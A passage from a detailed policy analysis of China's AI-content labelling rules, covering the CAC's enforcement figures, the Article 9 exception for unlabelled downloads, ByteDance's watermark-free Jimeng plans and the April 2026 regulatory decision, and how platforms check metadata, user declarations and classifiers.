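| ChinaTalk | Videos on TikTok | 34 million | 1.6% |
| ChinaTalk | Videos on Meta's services | 100 million | 0.5% |
| Steel and colleagues | Posts on TikTok | 269 million | 0.2% |
| OCPL | Video uploads on the Chinese internet | 130 million | 0.4% |
| Xinhua | AI audio and video clips, 2025 average | 5.5 million | 10% |

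Even the last figure compares mismatched sets of content. The 2 billion clips include audio, and presumably many clips that their makers never published, while some of the removals were neither audio nor video. Output was also growing so fast that the daily number by February 2026 was probably well above the 2025 average, which would make the share smaller.

The CAC's campaign may have lasted months, so comparing its removals with one day's output may also overstate their scale. If the campaign covered the whole period since 1 September, people would have made about 900 million AI clips in that time at the 2025 average, and the removals would equal 0.06% of them.

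The labelling rules also should not be judged by removals, because the remedy they prescribe for an unlabelled video is a notice, not deletion. According to Yu's article, Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and other large platforms added notices to more than 220 million pieces of content in the first four months, roughly 400 for every item in the CAC's removal total. Yu calls these statistics preliminary, and they cover text and pictures as well as video, but they suggest that counting only deletions misses most of what platforms did under the rules.

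Removal totals can support opposite conclusions. OCPL cites a CAC campaign that removed 960,000 items in two months and says this is very little compared with a single day's uploads. Xiong's essay on the Chinese rules, *The Label Mandate*, cites the same total as part of its evidence that labelling is "more than a paper requirement". Xiong dates the campaign to between April and June 2025, before the Labelling Measures took effect, so the total cannot show whether the Measures worked.

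These ratios don't measure how well the rules were working, because nobody knows how many published AI clips lacked a required label. Suppose people published all 5.5 million clips a day. The 540,000 removals would then equal about ten days' worth of unlabelled clips if 1% lacked a label, or about five hours' worth if half did. The author wonders whether the comparison is too harsh and suggests that the CAC meant its announcement mainly as a signal that it took the matter seriously.

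### Why the state might tolerate unlabelled video

The CAC is good at keeping some things off Chinese platforms. ChinaTalk notes that users will not find Mao Zedong sharing a beer with his rival Chiang Kai-shek, and will rarely see political dissent. It cites this as evidence that unlabelled video survives partly because Beijing tolerates it. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a platform can block pictures of Mao by searching for his face, whereas an AI-generated landscape may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a filmed one. A state could be very good at blocking banned images and poor at detecting AI-generated video without choosing to let unlabelled video through.

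The author's first explanation for this tolerance is economic policy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy and society. The author regards generative video as a pillar of that strategy. Chinese companies use generative video for micro-dramas (serials with very short episodes), marketing clips and product demonstrations by digital presenters. State media praise its economic potential, and state television has used it to turn classical poems into ink-wash animations.

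AI video was making money. The Star's *Chinese AI videos used to look fake. Now they look like money* (2026), a Bloomberg column, cites Kling, the video generator owned by Douyin's competitor Kuaishou, as early evidence that people will pay for AI video. Caixin Global's *China's Tech Titans Tussle in AI Video Gold Rush* (2026) reports that a 15-second Seedance 2.0 clip cost 13.8 yuan, more than a clip from rival models, and that customers still had to wait. An official of the netcasting association told Xinhua that combining generative AI with content creation was becoming "a key driver of growth".

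None of this shows that anybody told the CAC to be lenient about unlabelled video. The closest thing to documentary evidence is the CAC's own statement that it chose metadata over digital watermarks because metadata was cheaper. Yu's article adds that, also to save costs, the rules require the implicit label to record only the last platform that distributed the file, not every platform that did. Concern about costs therefore did weaken the system, but the CAC made these choices openly, while it was designing the rules. Yu's stated concern was also the burden on platforms, not the growth of AI video.

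The article's next explanation is that Chinese companies want users abroad. According to the article, a large share of the people who use Chinese AI video tools are in the Global South, and heavy restrictions would drive them to competitors that allow more creative freedom. This may explain a reluctance to censor what the models can depict, but it explains missing labels in China less well. A company can label its output at home and leave it unlabelled abroad. OCPL reports that ByteDance did roughly this, since its overseas service does not have to follow the Chinese rules.

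The article also describes state actors trying out deepfake presenters to spread pro-China and anti-US messages. The author found only a few documented cases and no sign of widespread use, so this part of the explanation carries little weight.

Clips that mock foreign rivals are more common. The author describes many videos about frustrated applicants for American work visas, American soldiers arresting the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and overweight Americans struggling on factory lines after the Trump administration's tariffs. The Ankler's *China's AI Made Slick Memes of Fat U.S. Workers* connects the factory clips with Kling, so a Chinese company subject to the labelling rules probably generated them. The Maduro clip is the strongest example because its maker presented it as live camera footage and a viewer could have taken it for news.

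The author thinks such clips circulate without much trouble because they flatter China and repeat familiar state narratives. But the article does not establish that they had no labels, or that platforms treated them more leniently than other unlabelled clips. It also describes unlabelled clips of an imaginary ancient town, which a regulator could ignore without any political motive. The evidence is consistent with a regulator that favours propaganda, but it is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the regulator pays little attention to any clip that does not threaten public order or harm an identifiable person.

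### Whom the labels serve

Zhang asked a more basic question in December, which the February article repeats: "what was the point of labelling as policy?" Labels might protect users from misinformation and build trust, but they might also be a stopgap that lets platforms escape responsibility for what they show.

The rules give the second possibility some support. If somebody posts an AI-generated video of a town that doesn't exist, with no metadata or declaration, the platform can say it followed the procedure as long as it checked the file, reminded the user to declare AI content and detected nothing. The user is at fault, but viewers still believe the town is real. But the platform can't use that defence once it discovers a fake disaster video that counts as prohibited information.

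Zhang also asked which uses of AI deserve which kinds of disclosure. The rules do not convincingly settle whether the real hill under artificial clouds needs a label, and a strict platform might add one where a lenient platform would not. OCPL argues that Chinese regulators do not expect complete compliance. They judge whether violations stay within a tolerable range and run occasional campaigns to remind companies and users that they are watching. On that view, the CAC could knowingly leave thousands of unlabelled landscapes online and still consider the system to be working.

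## The case that there was no contradiction

ByteDance's promotion and the CAC's removals are compatible if the watermark-free downloads were legal. Eleven months before Seedance 2.0 came out, the CAC had explained how such downloads could be legal. Article 9 of the Labelling Measures lets a generation service supply a file without an explicit label, and the person who publishes the file must then label it. On this view, the February campaign punished people who published AI content without labelling it, however they had obtained it.

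### The conditions of Article 9

Under Article 9, if a user requests content without an explicit label, the service may supply it after making clear in the user agreement that the user must label the content and is responsible for how they use it. The service must also keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months.

Suppose the Jimeng user from the flood example asks for a copy without the words "AI生成". Jimeng may refuse, because Article 9 permits it to supply the file but doesn't give the user a right to it. If Jimeng agrees, it does not have to ask for a reason or check the user's occupation. Article 9 doesn't mention payment, so a service may apparently charge for the copy, but payment does not replace any of the conditions.

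The user has to accept the agreement before receiving the file, but Article 9 does not require a separate contract or a warning at download. A clause in the general terms would probably be enough, even though many users will never read it.

If Jimeng supplied the flood clip on 12 February 2026, it would have to keep the logs until at least 12 August. Someone could first post the clip in September, when Jimeng might no longer have a record of who received it. Article 9 also does not require the logs to match each recipient to each file's number, which an investigator would need to trace a clip to an account.

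The CAC's Q&A of March 2025 explains how to obtain unlabelled content lawfully. Its explanation is slightly stricter than Article 9. It refers to users who ask on their own initiative (主动要求), and it allows the service to supply the file only if this breaks no other law. Before publishing the content or spreading it to the public, the user must declare that AI generated it and add an explicit label. The CAC therefore treats Article 9 as postponing the explicit label until publication, when the user becomes responsible for it.

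### The record that stays in the file

Article 9 does not affect the implicit label. When it announced the Measures, the CAC said that labels alert people and help the authorities trace content. Tracing depends mainly on the metadata. *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin, 2025) quotes Zhang Zhen, a senior engineer at China's national computer emergency response centre, as saying that the metadata fields keep content traceable throughout its life. In the flood example, the metadata would lead an investigator to Jimeng, whose logs could then lead to the user.

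The implicit label also protects viewers. If a copy supplied under Article 9 still has its metadata when it is uploaded, the platform should give it the firmest of its three notices, even if the user declares nothing. This is a good argument that the exception is safe, but it fails if the metadata is lost before the file reaches the platform.

### Why professional users wanted the exception

The CAC said that Article 9 responded to public concerns and the needs of industry, but did not name any industry. OCPL describes the users as commercial and professional, and gives the example of an artist who is willing to disclose using AI but does not want a large mark on the picture.

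The problem is worse in film and advertising, where an editor joins many short clips. Suppose an agency makes a one-minute advertisement from ten six-second Seedance clips, each with the minimum two-second label at its start. The words "AI-generated" would appear ten times, for a total of 20 seconds, although one label at the start of the finished advertisement would normally be enough. The Deep Synthesis Provisions forbid the editor from cutting or painting out the other nine. With unlabelled clips, the editor can add a single label after editing.

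Designers have a different reason. Many of the pictures and clips they generate are drafts for a colleague or client, and the public never sees them. Under the CAC's answer, the user has to add a label only before publication, so a draft that stays within the agency does not need one.

The exception may also reduce demand for removal tools. OCPL suggests that people turn to such tools when a lawful copy is too expensive or too complicated to get. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that basic tools were on sale for 9.9 yuan, about 1.40 US dollars. If services could not supply unlabelled files, some professionals would presumably buy a tool instead, and nobody would have a record of who held the unlabelled copies.

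### Downloading and publishing as separate acts

Xinhua's article also describes Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou. In August 2025, a few weeks before the Labelling Measures took effect, Wang posted an AI-generated video celebrating a new Maybach. People congratulated Wang, and "old friends" phoned to ask for loans. Wang actually owned a van worth less than a tenth of the Maybach's price. The video deceived nobody until Wang posted it, which is why, under the official reading, the user's duty arises at the moment of posting.

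| Act | Position on the official reading |
|---|---|
| A service meets the Article 9 conditions and supplies a clip without an explicit label | Lawful |
| The user keeps the clip or shows it to a client | No duty to label it yet |
| The user declares and labels the clip, then publishes it | Lawful |
| The user publishes it without a declaration or label | Breach of Article 10 |
| Somebody sells a tool for maliciously removing labels | Breach of Article 10 |

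The last row matters because the February cases included sellers of removal tools. A Doubao picture altered by such a tool may look identical to one that Doubao supplied without a label. But the service has no agreement with the user about the altered copy and no log of who received it, and the tool may also have deleted the metadata. The CAC can therefore punish the sale of the tool and still allow a service to omit the same label.

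The February cases were all against account holders and shops. That fits this reading, but it would also fit if generation services had not yet been examined in the campaign.

### The official reasons for a light design

In the official view, the exception is part of a system that the CAC deliberately kept cheap and easy to comply with. In its Q&A, the CAC said it aimed to improve safety at reasonable cost while helping AI spread into everyday uses. For this reason, it left digital watermarks and hidden labels inside AI-written text voluntary. It also gave companies about six months to study the rules and build the necessary functions.

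Yu Yonghe, the CAC bureau head whose article Geopolitechs translated, wrote that engineers widely regard digital watermarks as robust, but that small and medium-sized websites often lack the skill to use them. After consultations, and trials on several leading platforms, the drafters settled on visible labels and metadata, which are moderately difficult to implement. To limit the annoyance to users, they allowed a small "AI" corner mark for text, modelled on the trademark sign, and a short rhythm for audio that spells "AI" in Morse code.

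The argument about small websites is weaker for the largest companies. ByteDance later added an invisible watermark to Seedance output, so it was capable of using the technique. The CAC could have required watermarks from large generation services and exempted the rest, but it set the same minimum for everyone. Li Qiangzhi, of the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, argued in a commentary on the CAC's WeChat account that the system should develop in stages and treat different groups of companies differently. Yu also promised further work on watermarks and detection, which suggests that the CAC considered the light requirements a starting point.

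Officials and critics agree that the government wanted AI to grow, but they disagree about how this affected labelling. ChinaTalk treats growth as a reason to tolerate unlabelled video. Li argues that labels help the industry, because people who cannot tell what is real will reject AI content altogether. Zou Xiaoxiang, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, wrote in another commentary that the rules were meant to interfere as little as possible with making content. The CAC published both commentaries, so they are good evidence of how it wanted people to understand the rules, but not independent evidence that the design worked.

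### The figures for labels and notices

Yu's main evidence of success is the number of labels. According to preliminary statistics, in the first four months Doubao, DeepSeek and other large generation services labelled more than 150 billion items, and distribution platforms added the 220 million notices mentioned earlier. Yu did not say who compiled these statistics. Xinhua repeated them nine days later without the word "preliminary".

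The larger number is weaker evidence about video than its size suggests. It averages about 1.2 billion items a day, or between two and three for each of the 515 million people who were using generative AI in China in June 2025. Since the total includes text, chatbot answers probably account for most of it. The services also gave users more than 1 billion files containing AI labels. This figure is more relevant to downloads, but Yu did not separate video from other files or explicit labels from implicit ones, so the totals don't show how many files the services supplied under Article 9.

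MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026) reports larger totals from later in the rules' first year. By the first anniversary, Beijing's internet regulator had counted 597 billion items labelled at generation and more than 800 million labelled during distribution. These totals cover 68 companies in Beijing, while Yu's included platforms based elsewhere, such as Xiaohongshu in Shanghai, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate. Both sets of figures show that companies built labelling systems and used them on a huge scale, but neither shows how much content the companies failed to label.

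In the user survey that Yu cited, 60% of respondents also thought the labels gave an effective warning and helped them identify AI content. The secretariat of TC260, the committee responsible for the rules' supporting guides, carried out the survey, and Yu gave no sample size. Even if the result is accurate, it measures what people thought of the labels, not how often they correctly identified an AI video.

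### The Xi'an Jiaotong findings

Xinhua attributes two stronger claims to a research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The team reportedly found that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the rules took effect, and that investigators in one cross-border case of AI-generated fake news traced responsibility in 12 hours, compared with a previous average of 72. Xinhua does not name the researchers or any publication, and no paper with these findings appears to be public.

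The claim about scepticism is therefore hard to interpret. A rise of 40% could mean the share of sceptical users went from 50% to 70%, or from 10% to 14%. The team would have needed a comparable measurement from before September 2025, and Xinhua does not mention one. Even a careful before-and-after survey could not show that the labels caused the change, because AI use was growing quickly and realistic fakes were becoming more familiar. A study could give better evidence by randomly showing some people a feed with labels and others the same feed without them.

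It is also unclear whether more scepticism is good. People who doubt everything unfamiliar will doubt real footage of a flood as well as generated footage. Labels work if they help people tell the two apart, and reliable labels might make people less wary of unlabelled content. A general rise in suspicion doesn't show how many real and generated clips people classify correctly, which is the relevant measure.

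The claim about tracing is more specific, but it compares one case with an average of earlier cases. Xinhua does not say how many earlier cases there were or whether they were equally difficult. The new case may have been unusually easy, or the team may have chosen it because it went well, so it cannot show that the rules usually save 60 hours. Still, Xinhua credits the implicit label with the improvement. If that is right, the case supports the argument for Article 9, because omitting the visible text would not have slowed the investigation.

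### Enforcing the duty to label at publication

Critics can accept all this and still object that the rules depend on the person with the most to gain from hiding the label. Someone who wants a fake video of a flood to pass as news will not declare that it is AI-generated, and viewers usually know the poster only by a username.

Defenders can reply that the person is anonymous to viewers but not to the companies. Identity checks, metadata and the Article 9 logs should together connect a file to a person. This makes the duty enforceable in serious cases, such as fraud or a false report of a disaster, but does little about an unlabelled video of a landscape, because no investigator will spend even 12 hours tracing it.

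In May 2026 the CAC went further and ordered all platforms to make labelling a compulsory step before a user can publish a short video, as MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026) reports. In *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, a commentary published on a state news site, Zhang Xiaowen (2026) described this as a shift from punishing people afterwards to blocking unlabelled content in advance, and stressed that the target was malicious fakery rather than ordinary AI-assisted work. The compulsory step should help with people who forget or do not know the rule, but someone determined to deceive can still choose the wrong option. The change came three months after the Seedance release, so it cannot answer the objection as it stood in February.

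Stricter checks create a problem for honest users. 京报网's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026), a report on a Beijing news site, covers a user who sued a platform for classifying original work as unlabelled AI content. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese legal article, argues that the Labelling Measures lack remedies, impose overlapping duties and set inconsistent standards for meeting them. It calls for clear rules on incorrect labels but also favours exceptions that keep the law flexible as the technology changes.

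### Whether a membership counts as a request

A more serious objection is that the exception could cover more published video than the rule does. Article 4 makes the explicit label the norm for downloaded videos. But if a service gives every paying customer unlabelled files, the people who make the most AI video, and the most professional, may rarely download a labelled one.

Defenders can point out that Article 9 sets no limit on the number of users or files, and that each user must still add a label before publishing. Paying customers are also easier to trace than free users because they leave a payment record. These points are sound, but they do not settle whether a customer who buys a membership has "applied" for unlabelled content.

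Neither the Labelling Measures nor the CAC's answer defines an application, and lawyers' summaries have not defined it either. HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC*, for example, restates the condition as "if requested by the user" and does not discuss what form the request must take. OCPL comes closest to addressing the question. It treats paid watermark-free output as a commercial use of the exception and notes that the rules prescribe no pricing model. It also contrasts Jimeng's paid tier with Dramart, a ByteDance service for making short AI videos, which directs users to a watermark-free option and explains the legal requirements. OCPL presents Dramart's approach as the more straightforward way to comply, but does not conclude that the paid tier is illegal.

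The wording supports a distinction between memberships that let users switch the label off and those that remove it automatically. A member who switches it off for a download has asked for an unlabelled file. Article 9 does not require a reason or a form, so the switch could reasonably count as an application if the agreement already explains the member's duties. If the service instead removes the label from every member's files, someone who joined for faster generation would receive unlabelled videos without asking for them. That is difficult to reconcile with the CAC's description of a user who asks on their own initiative.

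## What ByteDance's products supplied, and the April 2026 decision against them

Article 9 protects ByteDance only if its watermark-free files met the conditions. There is little evidence about those files, and most of it comes from descriptions of Jimeng's membership plans. In April 2026 the CAC ruled that Jimeng and two other ByteDance products had not labelled AI content effectively, but it did not explain how their labelling was inadequate.

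### What Jimeng sold

*How to Use Seedance 2.0 in the US*, a guide from the video-editing software company CyberLink, lists Jimeng's prices in February 2026. Free members received daily points to spend on generation. The Basic plan included 1,080 points a month, faster generation and "No watermark", and new users could try it for seven days for 1 yuan, about 14 US cents. The Standard plan cost 119 yuan a month. The guide doesn't list "No watermark" as a benefit for free members, so their downloads presumably had a watermark of some kind.

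This agrees with OCPL's finding that Jimeng's paying users could get watermark-free output. However, both are outsiders' descriptions, not ByteDance's own account of which marks it removed, and the list of benefits doesn't show whether members had to switch the watermark off or Jimeng left it out automatically. Without that detail, nobody can tell whether members had requested unlabelled files, as Article 9 requires.

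The trial price also weakens the argument that the exception served professionals. An advertising agency may need clean clips for editing, but anybody could get them for a week for 1 yuan. Basic removal tools cost 9.9 yuan, about ten times as much, so a person planning a hoax would have had little reason to buy one. However, paying for the trial would have left a payment record with ByteDance, while buying a removal tool would not.

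Jimeng and Doubao both offered Seedance 2.0, and CyberLink reports that free users of Xiao Yun Que (小云雀), another ByteDance app, could make one video a day. *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026) describes the model as generating sound and picture together, but the app normally adds the words "AI生成" and the metadata record when it prepares the file for download. Two Seedance clips can therefore have different marks if they come from different apps, or from a free and a paid account on the same app.

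### Which mark was missing

"No watermark" could mean that Jimeng removed its logo, the explicit label or both. The logo seems more likely, because software companies commonly put a logo on free output and remove it for paying customers. A logo also usually stays on screen throughout, while the explicit label can disappear after two seconds, so more customers would probably pay to remove the logo.

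At least some paid files probably had no explicit label. In its February cases, the CAC treated an offer to remove Doubao's "watermark" as an offer to remove the AI label, which suggests that Chinese users and officials also call the label a watermark. OCPL's study, which compares the products with the law, treats Jimeng's paid output as a commercial use of Article 9, an exception ByteDance would not have needed if it had removed only a logo. However, OCPL's own loose use of "watermark" leaves some doubt.

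The phrase isn't evidence about the metadata either way. Customers can't see the metadata record, so they are unlikely to pay to have it removed, but ByteDance could still have failed to write it.

| Mark | Free Jimeng download, February 2026 | Paid Jimeng download, February 2026 | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | Probably present | Probably removed | None |
| Explicit label | Required, but not confirmed | Probably missing from at least some files | Required unless Article 9 applies |
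| Metadata record | Required, but not confirmed | Required, but not confirmed | Always required |
| Digital watermark | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Voluntary |

Anyone who kept a free and a paid file from February could find most of the missing information. Playing the first two seconds would show any logo or AI notice, and exiftool or a similar program could display any AIGC record in the header. A digital watermark is harder to rule out, because an outsider usually needs the company's own detector to find it.

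The files would have to be originals rather than copies downloaded from Douyin, because the platform must add its own details to the metadata. A new download from Jimeng would also be inconclusive, because the labelling may have changed since regulators ordered ByteDance to correct it in April 2026.

Even an original with a complete metadata record would not prove that the download was lawful, because ByteDance also had to meet Article 9's conditions on the user agreement and the logs. Anyone with a copy of the February agreement could check its terms, but only ByteDance and the authorities can check the logs.

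### The decision of 28 April 2026

The CAC announced its decision against the video editor Jianying, the character app Maoxiang and the Jimeng website 75 days after the official release of Seedance 2.0. The English version of the announcement in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) has only four sentences and reads like a machine translation of the full notice.

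The CAC said recent inspections had found that the three products did not "effectively" implement the labelling requirements. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 generative AI rules and the Labelling Measures. A product could have labelled much of its output and still not have implemented the requirements "effectively". The Chinese technology news site DoNews left that word out of its one-line summary, which makes the failure sound complete.

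At the CAC's direction, local internet regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problem, gave warnings and punished the staff responsible. English reports call the first measure a summons, an interview or a regulatory inquiry. All three translate 约谈, a meeting at which officials confront a company with its failings and tell it to fix them.

It is unclear what happened to the staff. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) refers to "strict penalties", and TechNode to "stricter accountability". Regulators may have fined individuals or required ByteDance to discipline its employees. The generative AI rules contain no penalty for individual staff, and the Cybersecurity Law's fines for managers generally require a refusal to make corrections or some harm. The CAC mentioned neither a refusal nor harm, so internal discipline is a reasonable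 guess.

None of the reports mentions a fine or a suspension of services. Chen and Cash report for Reuters that the CAC gave no details of the penalties, and their article includes no comment from ByteDance. GMT8 Press introduces the measures with "such as", so its list may be incomplete. Still, if the CAC wanted to deter other companies, it had good reason to publicise a large fine. The measures it announced, a warning and an order to make corrections, are among the mildest available under the generative AI rules.

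The CAC's reference to the Cybersecurity Law shows that it believes poor labelling can breach the law, although the text does not mention AI labels. But the CAC did not cite a specific article, so the decision does not establish that regulators can fine a company for a missing label alone.

TechNode also attributes to a CAC official the statement that there was no room for "compromise or circumvention". The remark is not in Jiang's report or GMT8 Press' translation, both of which cover the official's other comments. It may be TechNode's paraphrase of the demand that platforms strictly follow the rules, so it would be a mistake to read it as a criticism of watermark-free downloads.

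### Chinese apps under English names

Several English reports call the offending products CapCut and Dreamina, ByteDance's overseas brands. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration concluded investigation into CapCut, Jianying, Maoxiang, and Jimeng AI* lists CapCut and Jianying as if the CAC had investigated both. This appears to be a translation error, since the Chinese headline and summary on DoNews name only Jianying (剪映), Maoxiang (猫箱) and Jimeng (即梦AI). GMT8 Press calls the same app "Jianying" in its headline and "CapCut" in its text.

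The decision therefore concerned ByteDance's Chinese services. Nobody should cite it as a finding that CapCut users in other countries received badly labelled videos.

The investigation had "concluded" in the sense that the CAC had reached a finding, but the companies still had to make the changes it ordered. The CAC did not publish a deadline or say how inspectors would check the results.

### What the CAC did not disclose

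The CAC did not say which labels were missing, when the violations occurred or how many files were affected. It did not name Seedance or mention Article 9. So "not effectively implemented" could describe several failures with different consequences for the February downloads.

| Possible failure | Rule | Consequence for a watermark-free download |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary downloads had no visible label, or one that was too small or too brief | Article 4 and GB 45438-2025 | None, if the user had validly asked for an unlabelled copy |
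| Files had no AIGC record | Article 5 | Unlawful, even if the user had asked for no visible label |
| Jimeng supplied unlabelled files without a request, a suitable agreement or logs | Article 9 | Unlawful |
| The user agreement did not explain the labels | Article 8 | A breach by the service, and possibly a sign that the agreement also failed Article 9 |
| AI content that users shared inside an app had no notice | Article 6 | None, because this duty concerns publication |

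Jiang describes Maoxiang as a product where people create virtual characters and stories, share them and interact with them. A Seedance download setting on Jimeng can't explain a violation on Maoxiang. The CAC may have found a different fault in each product, but if they shared one, it was probably broader than a single model or membership plan.

The CAC did not name Doubao, which also offered Seedance 2.0. If ByteDance had left the model's output unlabelled in every app, inspectors should have found the same problem in Doubao. They may not have inspected it, or it may have labelled the clips correctly. If it did label them correctly, the fault lay in how particular apps exported or displayed content.

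Jimeng's violation may not have involved Seedance 2.0. The site also generates still images, and ByteDance had released two earlier video models, Seedance 1.0 and 1.5 Pro. Jianying is an editor whose users combine filmed and generated material, so ByteDance has to decide which edits call for a label. A wrong decision would be a labelling failure, but it would be little evidence of how Jimeng labels wholly generated clips.

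### What follows for the February downloads

The decision makes it more likely that some of Jimeng's February files broke the rules. The labelling duties had applied since September 2025, and the fault that inspectors found in the spring may well have been there from the start. It may also have been new, since ByteDance was adding features and moving Seedance into more of its products at the time. The CAC's word "recently" is consistent with both possibilities.

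The regulator's April 2026 decision contradicts the claim that ByteDance's labelling was generally in order. Jimeng's paid, watermark-free downloads attracted all the criticism, but they could still have been lawful under Article 9 if the failure was in how Jimeng labelled its free files.

The inspectors could equally have concluded that a membership does not count as a request, or that ByteDance kept inadequate logs. They could have checked, because in April ByteDance still had to keep its logs of unlabelled files from February.

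The CAC did not spell out a ruling against paid watermark-free plans, but this is weak evidence that it made none, since it did not spell out anything else either. Other companies would have needed to know about such a ruling, yet the announcement left them to guess which practice to avoid. Xinhua's explanation that AI material published online must include both visible labels and metadata did not help them. It is correct for publication, but it omits the stage at which a service may supply a file without the visible label.

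### The marks on overseas versions

ByteDance's overseas products took a different approach. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Seedance 2.0's output had an invisible watermark by the time the model reached CapCut. The article says the model was also available through the Dreamina website, the programming interfaces of ByteDance's cloud services BytePlus and Volcengine, and outside companies such as Higgsfield. It links the filter for real faces and copyrighted characters to CapCut, but does not limit the watermark to one product.

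If the watermark is in every clip wherever the customer bought it, ByteDance must add it before the clip reaches the customer's app. That would make it more dependable than a label that each reseller has to add. But the article describes a later release, so it isn't evidence that Jimeng's files had an invisible watermark in February.

Other reports say the overseas versions include visible watermarks and C2PA records, which use an international technical standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a media file. The claim about visible watermarks is hard to reconcile with OCPL's finding that ByteDance's overseas service produced output without watermarks by default. The accounts may describe different products or dates, or one may mean the logo and another the AI notice.

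A C2PA record serves much the same purpose as the Chinese metadata record, but the two are not interchangeable. C2PA records include a signature that reveals tampering, while such protection is optional in the Chinese format. A CapCut clip with a signed C2PA record could therefore have better evidence of its origin than a Jimeng clip but still lack the record that Douyin must check for.

Clips from the overseas and Chinese versions could also look the same to a viewer. For example, a default Dreamina clip and a paid Jimeng clip might both show a flooded street with no on-screen text, but only the Jimeng clip would have to contain the Chinese metadata record.

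### Changes after April and Seedance 2.5

The regulators' order required ByteDance to correct its labelling, but the CAC did not announce what the company changed. The closest it came to a progress report was a notice on a wider campaign against the misuse of AI, carried by Xinhua's news site on 2 September 2026. In it, the CAC credited Doubao and three rival chatbots, among other platforms, with doing more to implement labelling requirements. It gave no example of a new label or setting and did not name Jimeng, Jianying or Maoxiang, the three ByteDance products that had broken the rules, so the notice does not show whether their labelling improved.

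By then ByteDance had replaced Seedance 2.0 with Seedance 2.5, released on 31 July 2026. DoNews reports that the new model generates up to 30 seconds of video at once, twice the previous maximum, and that users can extend the clip in several rounds. They can supply up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files as references, and edit a clip at precise points in time.

The new model is subject to the same legal requirements as Seedance 2.0. DoNews does not mention labels in its summary of the release, and after the April decision it would be unwise to assume that a ByteDance product has every mark the law requires. Only a file from a Chinese account would show how ByteDance labels the model's output in practice.

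The minimum explicit label lasts two seconds, so it is less useful on longer clips. It covers 13% of a 15-second video but less than 7% of a 30-second one. If a user extended a clip to two minutes and exported it as a single file, a service could still meet the minimum with a two-second label at the start, visible for less than 2% of the running time. Anyone who began watching after the label disappeared would depend on the distribution platform's notice.

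Precise editing creates another problem, because the compulsory label goes at the opening of a video even if the edit comes later. If a user can upload filmed footage and have the model change three seconds in the middle, viewers would learn from the label that AI was used, but not which three seconds it changed. A further label at the edited section is optional.

ByteDance also continued to try to attract the professional users for whom unlabelled clips are most useful. After the release of Seedance 2.5, Jimeng launched a film and series brand called 即梦片场 (roughly, "Jimeng Film Set"), which DoNews describes as offering creators computing power, funding and distribution. A director assembling a film from hundreds of generated shots has a much better reason to ask for unlabelled clips than someone on a 1-yuan trial. If Jimeng also finances and distributes the film, it will be involved when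 the finished film needs a label.

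## Whether labels survive from download to viewer

A clip downloaded from Jimeng without the words "AI生成" does little harm if viewers see a notice beside it on Douyin or Xiaohongshu. The official defence of Article 9 depends on platforms adding that notice. They seem to do so fairly reliably when a file arrives with its metadata intact, but often fail when somebody has altered it. The Chinese evidence for this is limited, consisting mainly of one newspaper's test with still images, some journalists' searches and OCPL's study.

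### What a platform can check

A platform can look for signs of AI in the file's metadata, the user's declaration and the picture itself. The metadata check comes first because it takes almost no computation. Software reads one value from the AIGC record in the file's header, without analysing any frames.

The check works only if platforms can read records that other companies wrote. According to MLex, Beijing's internet regulator said in September 2026 that 68 companies in the city had largely made their labels recognisable across platforms. Xiong adds that Alibaba and Kuaishou had been extending their systems for reading and writing the metadata. Neither account includes a failure rate.

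People also lose the record by accident. OCPL lists screenshots, format conversion, exports from editing software and transfers between platforms as ordinary steps that can delete it. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) reports losing the metadata by saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere. This is a problem for the professional users whom Article 9 helps most. An agency that edits ten Seedance clips into an advertisement exports a new file, and its software may not copy the record across, so the agency could upload a video with no record in the header without trying to hide anything.

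In that case the platform depends on the user's declaration. Since May 2026 anyone publishing a short video has had to choose from six descriptions: fictional performance, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion, or no label needed. About a month later, reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV tested publishing on 12 platforms. CCTV's *六类标注必选其一* (2026) reports that ten of them required a choice before publication. JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao let the reporters publish with one click, although both had been testing the system since March.

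The CCTV reporters tested the form but did not test whether platforms verify the answers. "No label needed" is meant for recordings of real life, and choosing it adds nothing to the video's page, so it is the obvious choice for someone passing off a fake as real. A seller could also choose "marketing" for an AI-generated advertisement, which would complete the step without telling viewers that the advertisement is AI-generated.

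If the metadata and the declaration are both missing, the platform has to examine the picture. It can use classifiers, which are programs trained on examples to distinguish generated material from filmed material, and pass doubtful cases to human reviewers. Southern Metropolis Daily's *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台* (2026), an investigation by a Guangzhou newspaper, cites expert analysis that fully checking every upload in real time would require enormous server capacity and slow down uploads. Platforms therefore rely mainly on superficial checks for the first review, such as searching the metadata for keywords. Video adds to the work because a 15-second clip at 24 frames per second contains 360 pictures. A platform can save money by sampling a few of them, but it may then miss a fault that appears only briefly.

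Detection would be unreliable even with unlimited computing power. OCPL cites research in which detectors lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer, unfamiliar models. Detectors also flag genuine posts by mistake, and on a large platform even a low error rate affects many posts. Xiaohongshu receives more than 9 million posts a day. If 5% are AI-generated, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would miss 45,000 AI posts a day and put a false notice on 85,500 genuine ones. More than one notice in six would be wrong.

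Those rates are invented, but OCPL reports that digital artists struggle so often with notices saying their work may contain AI that some livestream themselves drawing to prove otherwise. A platform can reduce such errors by flagging only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more AI content. The official guidance on detection is voluntary, and OCPL calls it vague.

### The Southern Metropolis Daily test

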